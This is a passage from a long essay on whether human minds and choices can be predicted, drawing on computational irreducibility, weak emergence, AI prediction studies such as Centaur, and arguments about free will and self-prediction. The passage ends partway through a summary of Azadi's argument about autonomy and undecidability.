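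The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. The teams would have got an R² near zero whether evictions depended on genuinely random events, on a Rule 30-like calculation from the recorded variables, or on the landlord's debts, which the survey doesn't record.

Separating the causes would take different experiments. Missing data are the easiest to test for, by collecting more and seeing whether predictions improve. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that, for British people born in 1958, a language model used childhood essays to predict cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. So an essay may contain useful information that an ordinary survey misses. However, the total education someone receives may be easier to predict than grades in a single term.

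Measuring the role of chance would require restarting the same life from the same state several times. Testing for irreducibility would require a system as fully known as the model fly brain in the previous section. Neither is possible for a family. None of the 160 teams tried to simulate the families step by step, so their failure doesn't show that simulation was necessary or that it would have worked.

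The interviews suggest ordinary explanations. Bella's grades fell because her father died, and even a perfect simulation of her brain at age nine would not have included his death. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide. This is consistent with the work of Park and colleagues, who predicted people's current views rather than events six years away.

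### Whether a statistical forecast is a simulation

Centaur does much less computation than a brain simulation would. A network of its size needs roughly 140 billion calculations for each token (a word or part of a word). Binz and colleagues limited each participant's session to about 32,768 tokens, so reading a whole session takes at most about 4.6 quadrillion calculations. By the estimate in the previous section, a simple model of every neuron in a human brain would need about 120 quadrillion calculations to simulate one second of activity.

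This leaves out the computation used for training. Training Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which the simple brain model would perform in about 20 months. But the developers only had to train the network once, and it can then make predictions about any number of people.

Other people's brains did much of the remaining work in advance. The training data contains millions of choices, which are the results of mental processes that had already run, and Centaur can use them because people in similar situations often choose alike. Hashlife similarly reuses stored results in the Game of Life, though Centaur's matches are only approximate. Neither method saves much computation when a situation is really new.

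Centaur may therefore offer a shortcut for estimating how likely a person is to choose the left option. It isn't a shortcut for everything the person's brain does, because it doesn't output neural activity or passing thoughts, and on average it assigns a probability of only about 64% to the choice the person makes.

A network this large may still be simulating the chooser internally, in less detail. Binz and colleagues found some support for this. They predicted brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. But the brain and the network both have to keep track of the same rewards and options, so their activity could be related even if they process this information differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises inferring matching mechanisms from matching behaviour, and Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock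 that shows the same time as an analogue one but works differently. Namazova and colleagues mention AlphaFold, an AI system that accurately predicts a protein's shape without following how it folds.

Park and colleagues' results show that accuracy can't settle whether a predictor is simulating a person. The researchers also used gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that combines many short chains of yes-or-no questions. They trained the trees on how other people had answered the target question, then gave them a person's demographic facts and other survey answers. The trees scored 72.6%, close to the 72.8% that Claude scored when asked to imitate the person, though hardly anyone would say that the trees were simulating a human being.

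Claude's successes in that study often look more like reasoning about a person than running a copy of one. For example, it could infer that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. A friend could have made the same inference without reproducing anything that happened in the participant's head.

Still, a predictor can simulate other steps without simulating neurons. Suppose people in a simple reward task update a value for each option, as the Rescorla–Wagner model assumes. A network that learned to track those values would be simulating the person step by step at that level, much as a coarse-grained automaton follows its own rule without the original cells. Centaur doesn't simulate what happens in the brain during each choice, but when it runs on its own choices, it has to produce the first 99 before the hundredth, because each choice affects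 the rewards that follow.

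## Whether irreducibility limits the science of the mind

The forecasts in the previous section were often wrong, but their failures didn't show that a better method was impossible. Several philosophers and scientists have argued from general principles that part of the mind can never be predicted, or never be explained, however good the methods become.

### Weak emergence

Philosophers call a feature of a whole system emergent if it depends on the parts but also seems independent of them. A tornado consists of air and water molecules, but it behaves as a unit. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) gives the mind as another example, because a coherent flow of beliefs and desires somehow arises from the biochemistry of neurons. Proponents of strong emergence explain such cases by claiming that the whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic"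 and proposes a weaker notion.

Bedau considers a system whose parts change according to a fixed rule. He calls a large-scale state of the system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters the system later and the outcomes of any chance events.

Several of Bedau's examples come from the Game of Life. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, expands irregularly and throws off gliders, five-cell patterns that travel diagonally. Nobody knows a way to tell from the R pentomino's five cells whether the growth will ever end. People ran the program and found that the pattern settles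 down after 1,103 steps, with debris that fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau adds that a being that could calculate vastly faster would get the answer sooner, but would still have to simulate.

Weakly emergent states can still follow laws. Bedau describes starting the Game of Life from many random grids and counting how many soon produce a glider. The count gives the probability that a random grid will soon produce one, although finding out whether a particular grid does so usually takes a simulation.

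Bedau also describes a simulation of creatures that search for food and inherit both their search strategies and their own mutation rate. Too much mutation destroys good strategies, but too little prevents new ones from arising. The experimenters expected the rate to evolve to the range where these effects balance, between about 0.001 and 0.01, and it did. They also expected the rate to rise if the creatures needed new strategies. When they scrambled every creature's strategy at step 333,333, the rate rose, then fell again as the population recovered. Only simulation could give the exact course of these changes, but the experimenters correctly predicted their direction from a simple hypothesis. If minds are weakly emergent in the same way, psychologists can still discover laws by experiment, even if nobody can derive them from the behaviour of neurons without a simulation.

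One objection to Bedau's definition is that a state might count as emergent only until somebody finds a shortcut. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, answers with a theorem about a group of automata that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule chooses the signal according to how many automata are in each state. A computer can predict the group in polynomial time if the rule treats all states alike, for instance by checking only whether every state has the same number of automata. Prediction is PSPACE-complete if the rule singles out particular states, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Huneman concludes that this difference would remain even for a being with unlimited cognitive abilities.

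The conclusion is plausible, but nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time. Huneman also treats as fact that PSPACE contains more problems than NP, which is another open question. The theorem, like the results on Rule 110, concerns the worst case. Huneman's main examples are traffic jams, fads and segregated neighbourhoods rather than minds.

### Prediction by degrees

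Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, meaning prediction that covers every case, extends indefinitely into the future or is completely precise. No science achieves that. Instruments are noisy, ordinary computers store only 7 to 16 digits of each number, and even a textbook reaction such as carbon dioxide combining with water happens only if the molecules collide at the right angle and with enough energy. Scientists still call many things predictable because they treat predictability as a matter of degree.

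One such scale is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950. For n days and a choice between rain and sun, it is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on day i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares four imaginary forecasters over ten days, all of them rainy:

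| Forecaster | Days right | Confidence | Score for a right day | Score for a wrong day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 10 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Demon | 0 | 100% | – | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious | 6 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Bold | 6 | 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.66 |

On a day when Cautious is right, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. On a wrong day, Cautious gave rain only 40%, so the score is (0.4 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.72. Over six right days and four wrong ones, the score averages 0.48. Bold makes the same predictions but does worse because it is overconfident.

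Someone who gave rain and sun 50% each every day would score 0.5, so Cautious is hardly better than a forecaster who knows nothing, and Bold is worse. Prediction comes in degrees, as Tabatabaei Ghomi says, but a forecast can beat guessing and still be nearly useless. Predictions of button presses from a brain scan with 60% accuracy are about as good as Cautious's forecasts.

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this to set Bedau a dilemma. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can predict the system perfectly without simulating it, irreducibility can guarantee unpredictability, but then every physical system counts as emergent, because nobody can predict even a real pendulum perfectly. If a very good forecast counts as prediction, an irreducible system may still be predictable. There may be no formula for the position of the ball in a pinball machine, for example, but an expert player might still predict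 it with striking accuracy. Philosophers would also have to decide how much error to allow, and whether a system counts as emergent would depend on their choice.

A similar problem arises for Huneman, who holds that the interesting emergent systems are irreducible in detail but have stable regularities on a larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi asks how much detail a forecaster may discard before the system stops counting as unpredictable. Measuring emergence by degrees doesn't obviously help. In 2008, Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of simulation a result requires, but admitted that this amount might depend on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as a step.

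### Whether weak emergence survives

Bedau has a good answer to the charge that weak emergence is trivial. Air currents and measurement errors prevent perfect prediction of a real pendulum, but weak emergence concerns what follows from a given rule and given conditions. The definition therefore separates an ideal pendulum, whose equation has a shortcut, from the Game of Life, which apparently has none. This difference matters to anyone who has to compute a long-range forecast, although Tabatabaei Ghomi calls such a difference purely theoretical.

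Allowing some error doesn't always make prediction easy. Someone could build a computer in the Game of Life that carries out a long calculation and releases a single glider if the answer is yes. Predicting whether the glider will appear might take as much work as the whole calculation, even though the prediction is only one bit. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate solutions, but for others, such as finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network, even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Tabatabaei Ghomi's other example, the coarse-graining of Rule 110 into Rule 0, predicts only that one pattern will never reappear.

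A more modest form of weak emergence is therefore still defensible. One can ask whether any method answers a particular question, to within a stated error, with much less computation than a simulation. People choose the question and the error, but the answer then depends only on mathematics. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, makes a related distinction between objective unpredictability and the kinds of prediction that remain possible at emergent levels, such as qualitative forecasts made by comparing simulations with different settings.

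In this form, the question of whether the mind is weakly emergent has no single answer. The answer might be yes for a person's exact words next Tuesday and no for their vote, but nobody has proved either. Zwirn defended the link between emergence and irreducibility a year after Tabatabaei Ghomi criticized it, but had no proof even for Langton's ant.

### Landgrebe and Smith

A more sweeping argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), want to show that no machine can equal human intelligence. Their case depends on a claim about predicting brains:

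1. To emulate a system in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
3. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
4. Therefore nobody can emulate them in software.

They add that emulation is the only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person. They use "impossible" to mean ruled out by mathematics, like a general solution to the halting problem, and they compare the project to building a perpetual motion machine.

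Landgrebe and Smith agree with Wolfram that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that knowing those laws doesn't give anyone a formula for what a complex system will do. But Wolfram treats physical processes as computations, so on his view a computer can always follow an irreducible process one step at a time, though predicting a mind exactly may take a great deal of computation. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a computer or any other kind of machine, and they hold that no amount of computation would let anyone predict a mind exactly.

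According to Landgrebe and Smith, even friendly audiences usually reply that their book repeats the mistake of earlier sceptics about technology. They answer that modelling a mind would require discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. This answer is evidence that the problem is difficult, but not that it is insoluble, because no law forbids models of complex systems in the way the laws of thermodynamics forbid perpetual motion machines.

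"Predict" also seems to have two meanings in the argument. If it means forecasting a particular system in full detail, the second premise is plausible but the first is false. A climate model can produce realistic storms without forecasting the weather on any given date, and an emulated brain could likewise think without matching any living person. If "predict" includes partial success, the second premise is false. In most tests, the model fly brain described earlier correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis.

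Some of the supporting evidence is weak too. Landgrebe and Smith note that the standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics, but neuroscientists have written equations for neurons since the 1950s. A heading in Landgrebe and Smith's book describes conversation machines as "doomed to fail", yet an AI conducted all the long interviews in the study by Park and colleagues. Interviewing is only one kind of conversation, but the result is hard to reconcile with such a general claim.

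### Codes hidden among neurons

Another argument concerns explanation more than forecasting. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, ask why neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour. They give several ordinary reasons, such as small studies, badly chosen categories and different brains doing the same thing in different ways. They also suggest that some links may lie behind a "complexity barrier".

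Ozkirli and colleagues imagine an animal with 60 neurons, each either active or silent. It always lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. The neurons have 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of activity, which is more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang, and each presentation of a colour produces a new pattern. They say that if the code is fully combinatorial, meaning that no smaller group of neurons is enough to identify the colour, researchers will never find the rule that connects the patterns with the colours or the movements. They compare this to encryption, where the coded text contains the whole message but is useless without the key.

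A large number of patterns isn't enough to hide a rule, however. Suppose the animal lifts its right limb whenever an odd number of its 60 neurons are active, and the patterns are otherwise random. The activity of any 59 neurons gives no clue to the movement, so the code is fully combinatorial. But researchers who suspected that the movement was the exclusive-or of some of the neurons could solve simultaneous equations to identify those neurons from little more than 60 recordings. The barrier requires a code that also resists clever methods, as good encryption does.

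Ozkirli and colleagues write that such barriers exist in principle if P and NP are different. Encryption needs a stronger assumption, because its problems must be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. Even if such codes exist, evolution may not have produced them in brains. *A statistical mechanical problem?* points out that neurons don't vary independently and that many brain states can lead to the same behaviour, both of which make decoding easier. In the button-press experiments, a few hundred neurons were enough to make useful predictions, so at least some of the brain's code is not fully combinatorial.

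The imaginary animal is also perfectly predictable. Anyone who sees the colour knows which limb will move, without recording any neurons. Ozkirli and colleagues recognise that one can bypass a barrier in this way, and give Huntington's disease as a real example. People with the disease have too many repeats of a short sequence on chromosome 4, and those with more repeats die earlier. Doctors can use the number of repeats to predict the course of the disease, but nobody can yet predict it reliably from the neurons through which the gene acts. A complexity barrier may therefore prevent neuroscientists from explaining a behaviour that anyone can predict.

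### Hard tasks, hard forecasts and hidden theories

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij uses computational complexity to help the science of the mind. Her paper *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) starts from the fact that people think with limited neurons and time. If a theory implies that people routinely solve a problem no realistic computer could solve, it must therefore be wrong or incomplete.

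For example, suppose a theory holds that people always choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and with 50 items there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets. A psychologist could revise the theory so that people settle for a good set, or find the best one only in easy cases. Van Rooij also allows a task to take exponential time in some quantity that stays small in everyday life. With k = 5 and n = 1,000, a task that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs only 32,000, whereas 2ⁿ is a 302-digit number. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* reviews 30 years of similar work on vision, which checks whether proposed explanations fit the brain's fixed resources.

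A task can be hard for a brain without making the brain hard to predict. Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, scanned people while they solved knapsack problems and found a network of regions whose activity varied with the problem's difficulty. This finding is about how the brain handles hard problems, and it doesn't show how hard the brain is to predict. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers mentally is extremely hard, but anyone can predict that most people will give up. It is difficult to predict which number a person will name when asked for one between one and ten, even though the task is easy.

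Discovering a theory of a system is a different problem from predicting what the system will do. An observer could reconstruct Rule 30's eight-entry table from a few rows, yet nobody knows how to predict row one million with little computation. The 60-neuron animal is easy to forecast, but its theory might be impossible to discover.

Computational irreducibility concerns only how much computation it takes to forecast a process. It is compatible with van Rooij's thesis, because simulating Rule 30 step by step is tractable even if there is no much faster way to predict the result. Likewise, a person's thinking could take little enough computation for a brain to carry out and still have no shortcut for predicting it.

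Maguire and Maguire (2011), in *Understanding the complexity of the mind*, argue that the theory of the mind will get ever harder to discover. In their view, a scientific theory compresses observations, as Kepler's three laws compress centuries of planetary positions. They suggest that the mind is a "deep" object, in which each regularity scientists extract leaves a remainder that is harder to compress, so the work never ends. They support this with theorems about systems that try to process themselves.

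Those theorems don't clearly apply, because thousands of scientists studying one person's brain are not a system processing itself. "Deep" also comes from Charles Bennett's idea of logical depth. A mind that is deep in his sense could have a short theory whose consequences take a long time to work out. It is reasonable to expect diminishing returns, but Maguire and Maguire offer the idea as speculation, and a science with diminishing returns can still produce good forecasts.

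### A chess player made of cells

The best-known argument that minds are predictable despite their complexity also uses the Game of Life. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a chess computer built in it, which is possible in principle because streams of gliders can act as logic gates, and enough gates make a universal computer. An observer who knew only the rules for cells could predict the computer's next move by updating a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10¹⁸ updates, while one who realised that the pattern was playing chess could predict it by looking for a good move.

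Dennett calls this second method the intentional stance. The forecaster treats the system as an agent with beliefs and goals, works out what it ought to do given them, and predicts that it will do so. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every bit, even if the description is sometimes wrong. Huneman observes that Dennett's patterns seem to depend on people's ability to recognize them, but that one can also define them by properties that don't depend on an observer, such as symmetry and redundancy.

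Like Hashlife, this is a shortcut in a universal system, but it predicts much less than a simulation does. It gives a likely move, but not the state of the cells or the step at which the move will appear. A forecaster can also ignore the cells but still has to analyze the chess. If the machine examines a million positions before it moves, a forecaster who wants to be right in difficult positions may have to examine about as many. The machine's choice of moves could then be irreducible at the level of chess, though simulating it at that level would still take far less computation than simulating every cell.

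Prediction from goals works best when only one action serves the goal. If a chess player in check has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict it. If five moves are about equally good, the choice may depend on details of the program that have nothing to do with winning. A forecaster also can't predict the individual moves of a much better player, but even a beginner can be almost certain that a grandmaster will win.

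A fault can make the method fail completely. If a stray glider hits the machine's circuits, the machine may stop playing chess, and the observer has to go back to tracking gates or cells. A stroke can have a similar effect on a person.

People are harder to predict than a chess machine built only to win, because their goals are less clear and often conflict. In the economic games described earlier, for example, Claude's forecasts were too close to what a player who wanted only money would do. The intentional stance is most reliable for ordinary actions with obvious reasons, such as leaving a burning building. It helps little in predicting someone's next word, because many words could serve the same purpose.

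### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram himself now offers an explanation of why such forecasts succeed. *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) argues that science is possible, even though irreducibility is so common, because every irreducible system also has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, where limited computation is enough to make predictions.

A system can have infinitely many pockets of reducibility without any of them being useful. For example, in the pattern that Rule 30 grows from one black cell, every cell more than t places from the centre in row t is white. This fact gives infinitely many correct forecasts with almost no computation, but none of them is interesting. A science of the mind needs pockets that cover the questions people ask.

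Wolfram's essay on bigger brains gives some reason to expect that thought has robust large-scale descriptions. A human brain receives signals from a few million sensors but controls only a few hundred "actuators", mostly muscles, so its activity has to end in a small stream of decisions. People also share their thoughts by packaging them into concepts, for which a typical language has about 30,000 common words. The same sentence has to produce comparable thoughts in brains whose detailed activity differs. Communication would fail if those thoughts depended on every neuron, so its success is evidence that some robust large-scale descriptions exist, though not that one can predict the next thought from them.

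In the same essay, Wolfram writes that what brains do seems "distinctly weaker" than general computation. They have a fixed number of neurons and a small working memory, and he thinks a system able to handle arbitrary computation would behave less like a brain and more like a typical process in nature. His 1985 argument relied on physical systems that can act as universal computers, and under the Principle of Computational Equivalence, most complicated processes have the same high level of computational sophistication. If people's decisions come from a weaker kind of computation, neither argument shows that the decisions are irreducible, even if the neural activity behind them is.

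Wolfram still holds the general claim. He repeats in *What Is Ruliology?* (January 2026) that one often can't do better than to run a program and see what happens. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (October 2026), he still treats irreducibility as the central phenomenon in the study of simple programs, but he also hopes for a general theory of biological forms, in which evolution acts on the complicated behaviour that irreducibility supplies. He doesn't expect such theories to be complete. In the 2025 essay, he writes that the network of pockets itself becomes irreducible if one explores it far enough.

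An apparent pocket of reducibility can also turn out not to be one. MathWorld, drawing on Wolfram's 2026 writings, warns that a regularity can hold across a finite number of observations and then fail in a later case. A proof can rule this out for some properties of a program, but psychologists have to rely on observations.

Wolfram and Tabatabaei Ghomi therefore agree more than their language suggests, since both accept that a system can be irreducible in detail and still predictable in many respects that matter. Wolfram still holds that some questions will have no shortcut, and Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument doesn't disprove this. But the idea of pockets of reducibility makes Wolfram's claim harder to test on minds, because he can attribute any successful forecast of human behaviour to a pocket and any failed one to irreducibility. A testable version would have to name in advance a question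 that has no shortcut, such as what someone will say an hour from now.

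## Free will, self-prediction and whether a predictor must contain the mind

Wolfram also uses irreducibility to explain why people seem to have free will. If the brain follows definite laws, then those laws, the brain's present state and later sensory input determine every later decision. In *A New Kind of Science*, he argues that decisions still look free because a computation with no shortcut produces behaviour that seems "free of obvious laws".

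The explanation relies on the difference between determinism and predictability. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, whether or not anyone can predict it. Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Jason Cawley* (2003) summarises a talk in which Cawley, who did research for the book, contrasted Wolfram's view with two others: that nothing causes the will, and that a simple scheme can predict it. On Wolfram's account, a decision can be fully caused even if nobody can use those causes to predict it.

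Compatibilists think people can have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists disagree. Adding chance doesn't obviously give people free will. Lloyd (2013) points out in *A Turing test for free will* that people usually toss a coin when they can't decide for themselves, and the result of the toss then settles the choice.

Explaining why the will seems free doesn't settle whether it is free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, quote the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who called Wolfram's account "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". Bringsjord added that Wolfram never even hints that our decisions are free. That isn't quite fair, because Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science that people who follow definite rules can "in a meaningful way show free will". But the main objection stands, because irreducibility alone doesn't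 give a system free will. For example, nobody thinks the cells in the centre column of Rule 30 choose their colours, even though the column may well be irreducible.

### Why people can't always predict themselves

Lloyd offers a mathematical version of the same explanation. He models anyone who has to answer yes or no as a Turing machine, which he calls a decider. If deciders have no time limit, no program can determine in every case whether a decider will reach a decision, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

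Real deciders have limited time, like the dog in Lloyd's example, which has to fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment. If a decider has at most T steps, simulating it will reveal its decision. But the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem shows that any method that works for every such decider must sometimes take more than T steps.

Lloyd then lets deciders answer questions about other deciders, including themselves. By the same argument, a decider can't always predict its own decisions in the time it takes to make them. He concludes that simulating your own decision-making takes more work than deciding, and that this is why a decision feels open until you have made it.

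Lloyd turns this into a test that deciders give themselves. It has four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partially?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions in Lloyd's test and no to the last will probably believe that they have free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and can't model itself. A smartphone's operating system could pass, since it allocates memory to itself as well as to other programs and can't predict its decisions without running its algorithms. Lloyd stresses that passing the test doesn't require consciousness.

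Some of Lloyd's conclusions are stronger than his proof. The proof shows that a general method must take longer for some decisions, but he also writes that predicting people takes at least as much effort "on average" and that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. Yet a person who has had coffee every morning for ten years can predict tomorrow's choice in a second, which is consistent with the theorem.

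One of Lloyd's own stories counts against his explanation. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. He could have used the same shortcut by remembering his earlier lunches, yet the choice still felt free. At least in this case, the feeling can't have come from his choice being hard to predict.

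The theorem also does little to rule out other people predicting a decider's choice. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, observes that slightly more computing power than the decider's is enough. A predictor with a faster computer and a full description of the decider could run the simulation, seal the answer in an envelope and open it after the decision.

### Telling people what they will do

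A prediction of someone's choice has to be kept from them because, if they read it, they may decide to do something else. In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that this gives people a kind of freedom even if their brains are completely deterministic. An observer might correctly predict a choice in secret, but if the chooser came to believe the prediction, that belief would change the chooser's brain, and the prediction might no longer be correct. MacKay concluded that the chooser would not be bound to accept any prediction of a free choice.

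Philosophers call the general problem the paradox of predictability. It has nothing to do with how complicated the chooser is. Suppose a lamp has a sensor that reads a card with the word "on" or "off", and a simple circuit then switches the lamp. There are only four ways to build the circuit:

| Circuit | Lamp after "on" | Lamp after "off" | Cards that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | On | On | "On" |
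| Always off | Off | Off | "Off" |
| Does what the card says | On | Off | Both |
| Does the opposite | Off | On | Neither |

The last lamp is as reducible as a system can be. Anyone who has seen the card knows immediately what the lamp will do, and a predictor who plans to show it "on" can secretly write down "off" and be right. But the predictor can't show the lamp a correct prediction, even with more computing power, because the lamp does the opposite of whatever the card says.

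The defiant program in the diagonal proof works the same way, except that it has to compute the prediction itself, so it needs enough time to run the predictor. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that people who wanted to be unpredictable could do this too, by working out even a secret prediction and then doing the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven had assumed both sides have time to finish. The predictor and the chooser each have to work out what the other will calculate, so they can't both finish first.

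A predictor can be right about some contrarians if it announces a probability instead of a definite prediction. Suppose that someone who hears a forecast of p presses a button with probability g(p). The forecast is right if g(p) = p. If g has no jumps, at least one such p exists. Herbert Simon used this fact in 1954 to show that a published election forecast can be correct even if voters react to it. For a mild contrarian with g(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast is 50%. But if someone always presses after a forecast of 50% or less and never presses after a higher one, no forecast is right.

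More recently, the philosopher Jenann Ismael has argued that devices like the defiant lamp are possible in a deterministic world. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor inside the world can always announce what will happen next. This limits prediction, but it's a poor basis for free will, because the lamp can defy predictions without having any freedom.

### A breakfast computed in a safe

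Krumm and Müller try to say more directly what would make a deterministic decision a person's own. They imagine a cook called John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and other mornings he makes pho in memory of a trip to Vietnam.

One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly. They load the data into a computer that will simulate the night and the next morning, then lock the computer in a safe. Physics is deterministic in this story, and nothing will enter the apartment before breakfast. If the simulation finishes before dawn, the scientists can show John that they knew about the omelette before he thought of his wife. If it finishes after breakfast, they can open the safe in front of him and point out that nothing he thought that morning could have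 affected the result.

Krumm and Müller argue that whether John has free will can't depend on which of these happens, because in both cases a machine that had only the previous evening's data reproduced his decision. They conclude that the speed of the prediction is irrelevant to free will, which would make computational irreducibility and Lloyd's theorem largely irrelevant too.

This is a good argument about whether John's decision was fixed. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson says that if he made a choice and was then shown a card that had correctly predicted it, he would take this as evidence that he has no free will. By Krumm and Müller's reasoning, a printout that finished a week late should be equally strong evidence, so long as the computer used only data from before the choice. Speed still matters for other kinds of freedom, because someone who knows at midnight that John will make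 an omelette can hide the eggs to stop him.

Krumm and Müller think the important question is how the computer got its answer. If it predicted the omelette without anything that corresponds to John's memory of his wife, he is right to worry that his thoughts didn't matter. But perhaps every successful simulation has to contain such a memory. If so, and if John is the pattern of thoughts and feelings rather than the matter in his apartment, then the safe contained another copy of John, and John was the source of the decision in both places.

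A process has computational sourcehood if other systems can typically reproduce its outputs only by running a nearly exact step-by-step simulation of everything relevant to how the process works, however long that takes.

Sourcehood differs from irreducibility because it also restricts slow methods of prediction. Suppose a calculation about prime numbers always correctly predicted what John would eat for breakfast, but took a thousand years for each prediction. John's decisions could still be irreducible, since such a slow calculation isn't a shortcut. But they would lack computational sourcehood, because nothing in the calculation would correspond to his wife or Vietnam.

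### The conjecture about universal machines

Krumm and Müller conjecture that sourcehood is common. They try to state this precisely for Turing machines, conjecturing that every universal machine U, for most machines T, reproduces T's output by simulating T step by step.

Textbook universal machines work this way. The one that Krumm and Müller examine, U, keeps a copy of the simulated machine T's tape on its own tape, next to a list of T's rules. In each cycle, U finds the rule that applies, updates the copy and moves a marker to T's new position. At the end of a cycle, anyone can read T's exact state from U's tape.

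In their formal definition, U simulates T if one can read off T's successive states, in order, by applying a single "simple" function to U's successive states. The same function must work for every input, and it may skip states in which U is partway through a cycle.

The conjecture is false if it has to cover every T. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that computes an enormous prime number, ignores it and outputs nothing. A universal machine could check for this description and stop at once. Adding unused internal states to the wasteful machine produces infinitely many variants, which the same check can detect. Requiring U to simulate infinitely many machines, rather than all of them, is therefore too weak, because they might all be trivial variants of one another. The next version requires U to simulate a "sufficiently diverse" set of machines.

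Whether that version is true depends on which functions count as simple. Krumm and Müller tried several answers:

| Functions allowed | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one that changes nothing | A machine simulates only virtual duplicates of itself | Proved |
| All computable functions | A clock simulates every machine | Proved |
| Functions that run in linear time | A clock still simulates every machine | Proved |
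| Any that seem simple intuitively | A universal machine can hide its simulation by encryption | Informal argument |

The clock is a Turing machine that ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at each step. The function "reads off" T's state after t steps by counting t marks and then running T itself for t steps. The function therefore computes T's state, but the definition attributes that computation to the clock. A tight time limit doesn't prevent this, because running T for t steps takes only about as long as reading t marks.

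The encrypting machine has the opposite problem. It simulates T one step at a time, but keeps T's working memory encrypted except for the one or two cells it is using. The key is a sequence of bits that take exponentially long to compute, so no simple function can recover T's state. Krumm and Müller don't give a full proof, and their argument depends on three assumptions about what such a function would have to do. If their argument is right, the definition fails to recognise a step-by-step simulation.

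Krumm and Müller's final version no longer requires the function to be simple, but it does require the function to preserve structure. If two states of T are nearly the same, there must be nearly identical states of U that represent them. Textbook machines meet this requirement, because changing one symbol on T's tape means changing only a few on U's. Krumm and Müller show that the clock does not meet it under a natural way of measuring the difference between states, since changing one bit in T's state can require a vastly different clock state.

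The encrypting machine seems to pass, because its method changes one encrypted bit for each bit of T's memory that changes. But modern ciphers scramble whole blocks, so changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the coded text. A universal machine that used such a cipher on its entire memory might defeat this version too, unless "nearly the same" means something subtler than differing in only a few bits. Krumm and Müller suspect that a subtler definition is needed, but they don't have one, so the conjecture is neither proved nor refuted.

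Even a proof of the conjecture might not apply to John. The conjecture concerns universal machines, which must reproduce every output of every machine, but a computer built to predict John needs to work only for John. It also covers only most machines, and a human brain may not be typical. Finally, it requires exact outputs. The statistical predictors described earlier do fairly well without any obvious copy of the person, so they may be counterexamples to a looser version of the conjecture that requires only approximate predictions.

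### Deriving agency from undecidability

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove in four main steps that every truly autonomous system is unpredictable from outside.

1. A system is autonomous if its internal states don't depend only on its current input, if it generates actions from those states, and if it can both sense and change its surroundings.
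2. An autonomous system that can pursue arbitrary goals must be a universal computer.
3. Some questions about what a universal computer will eventually do are undecidable.
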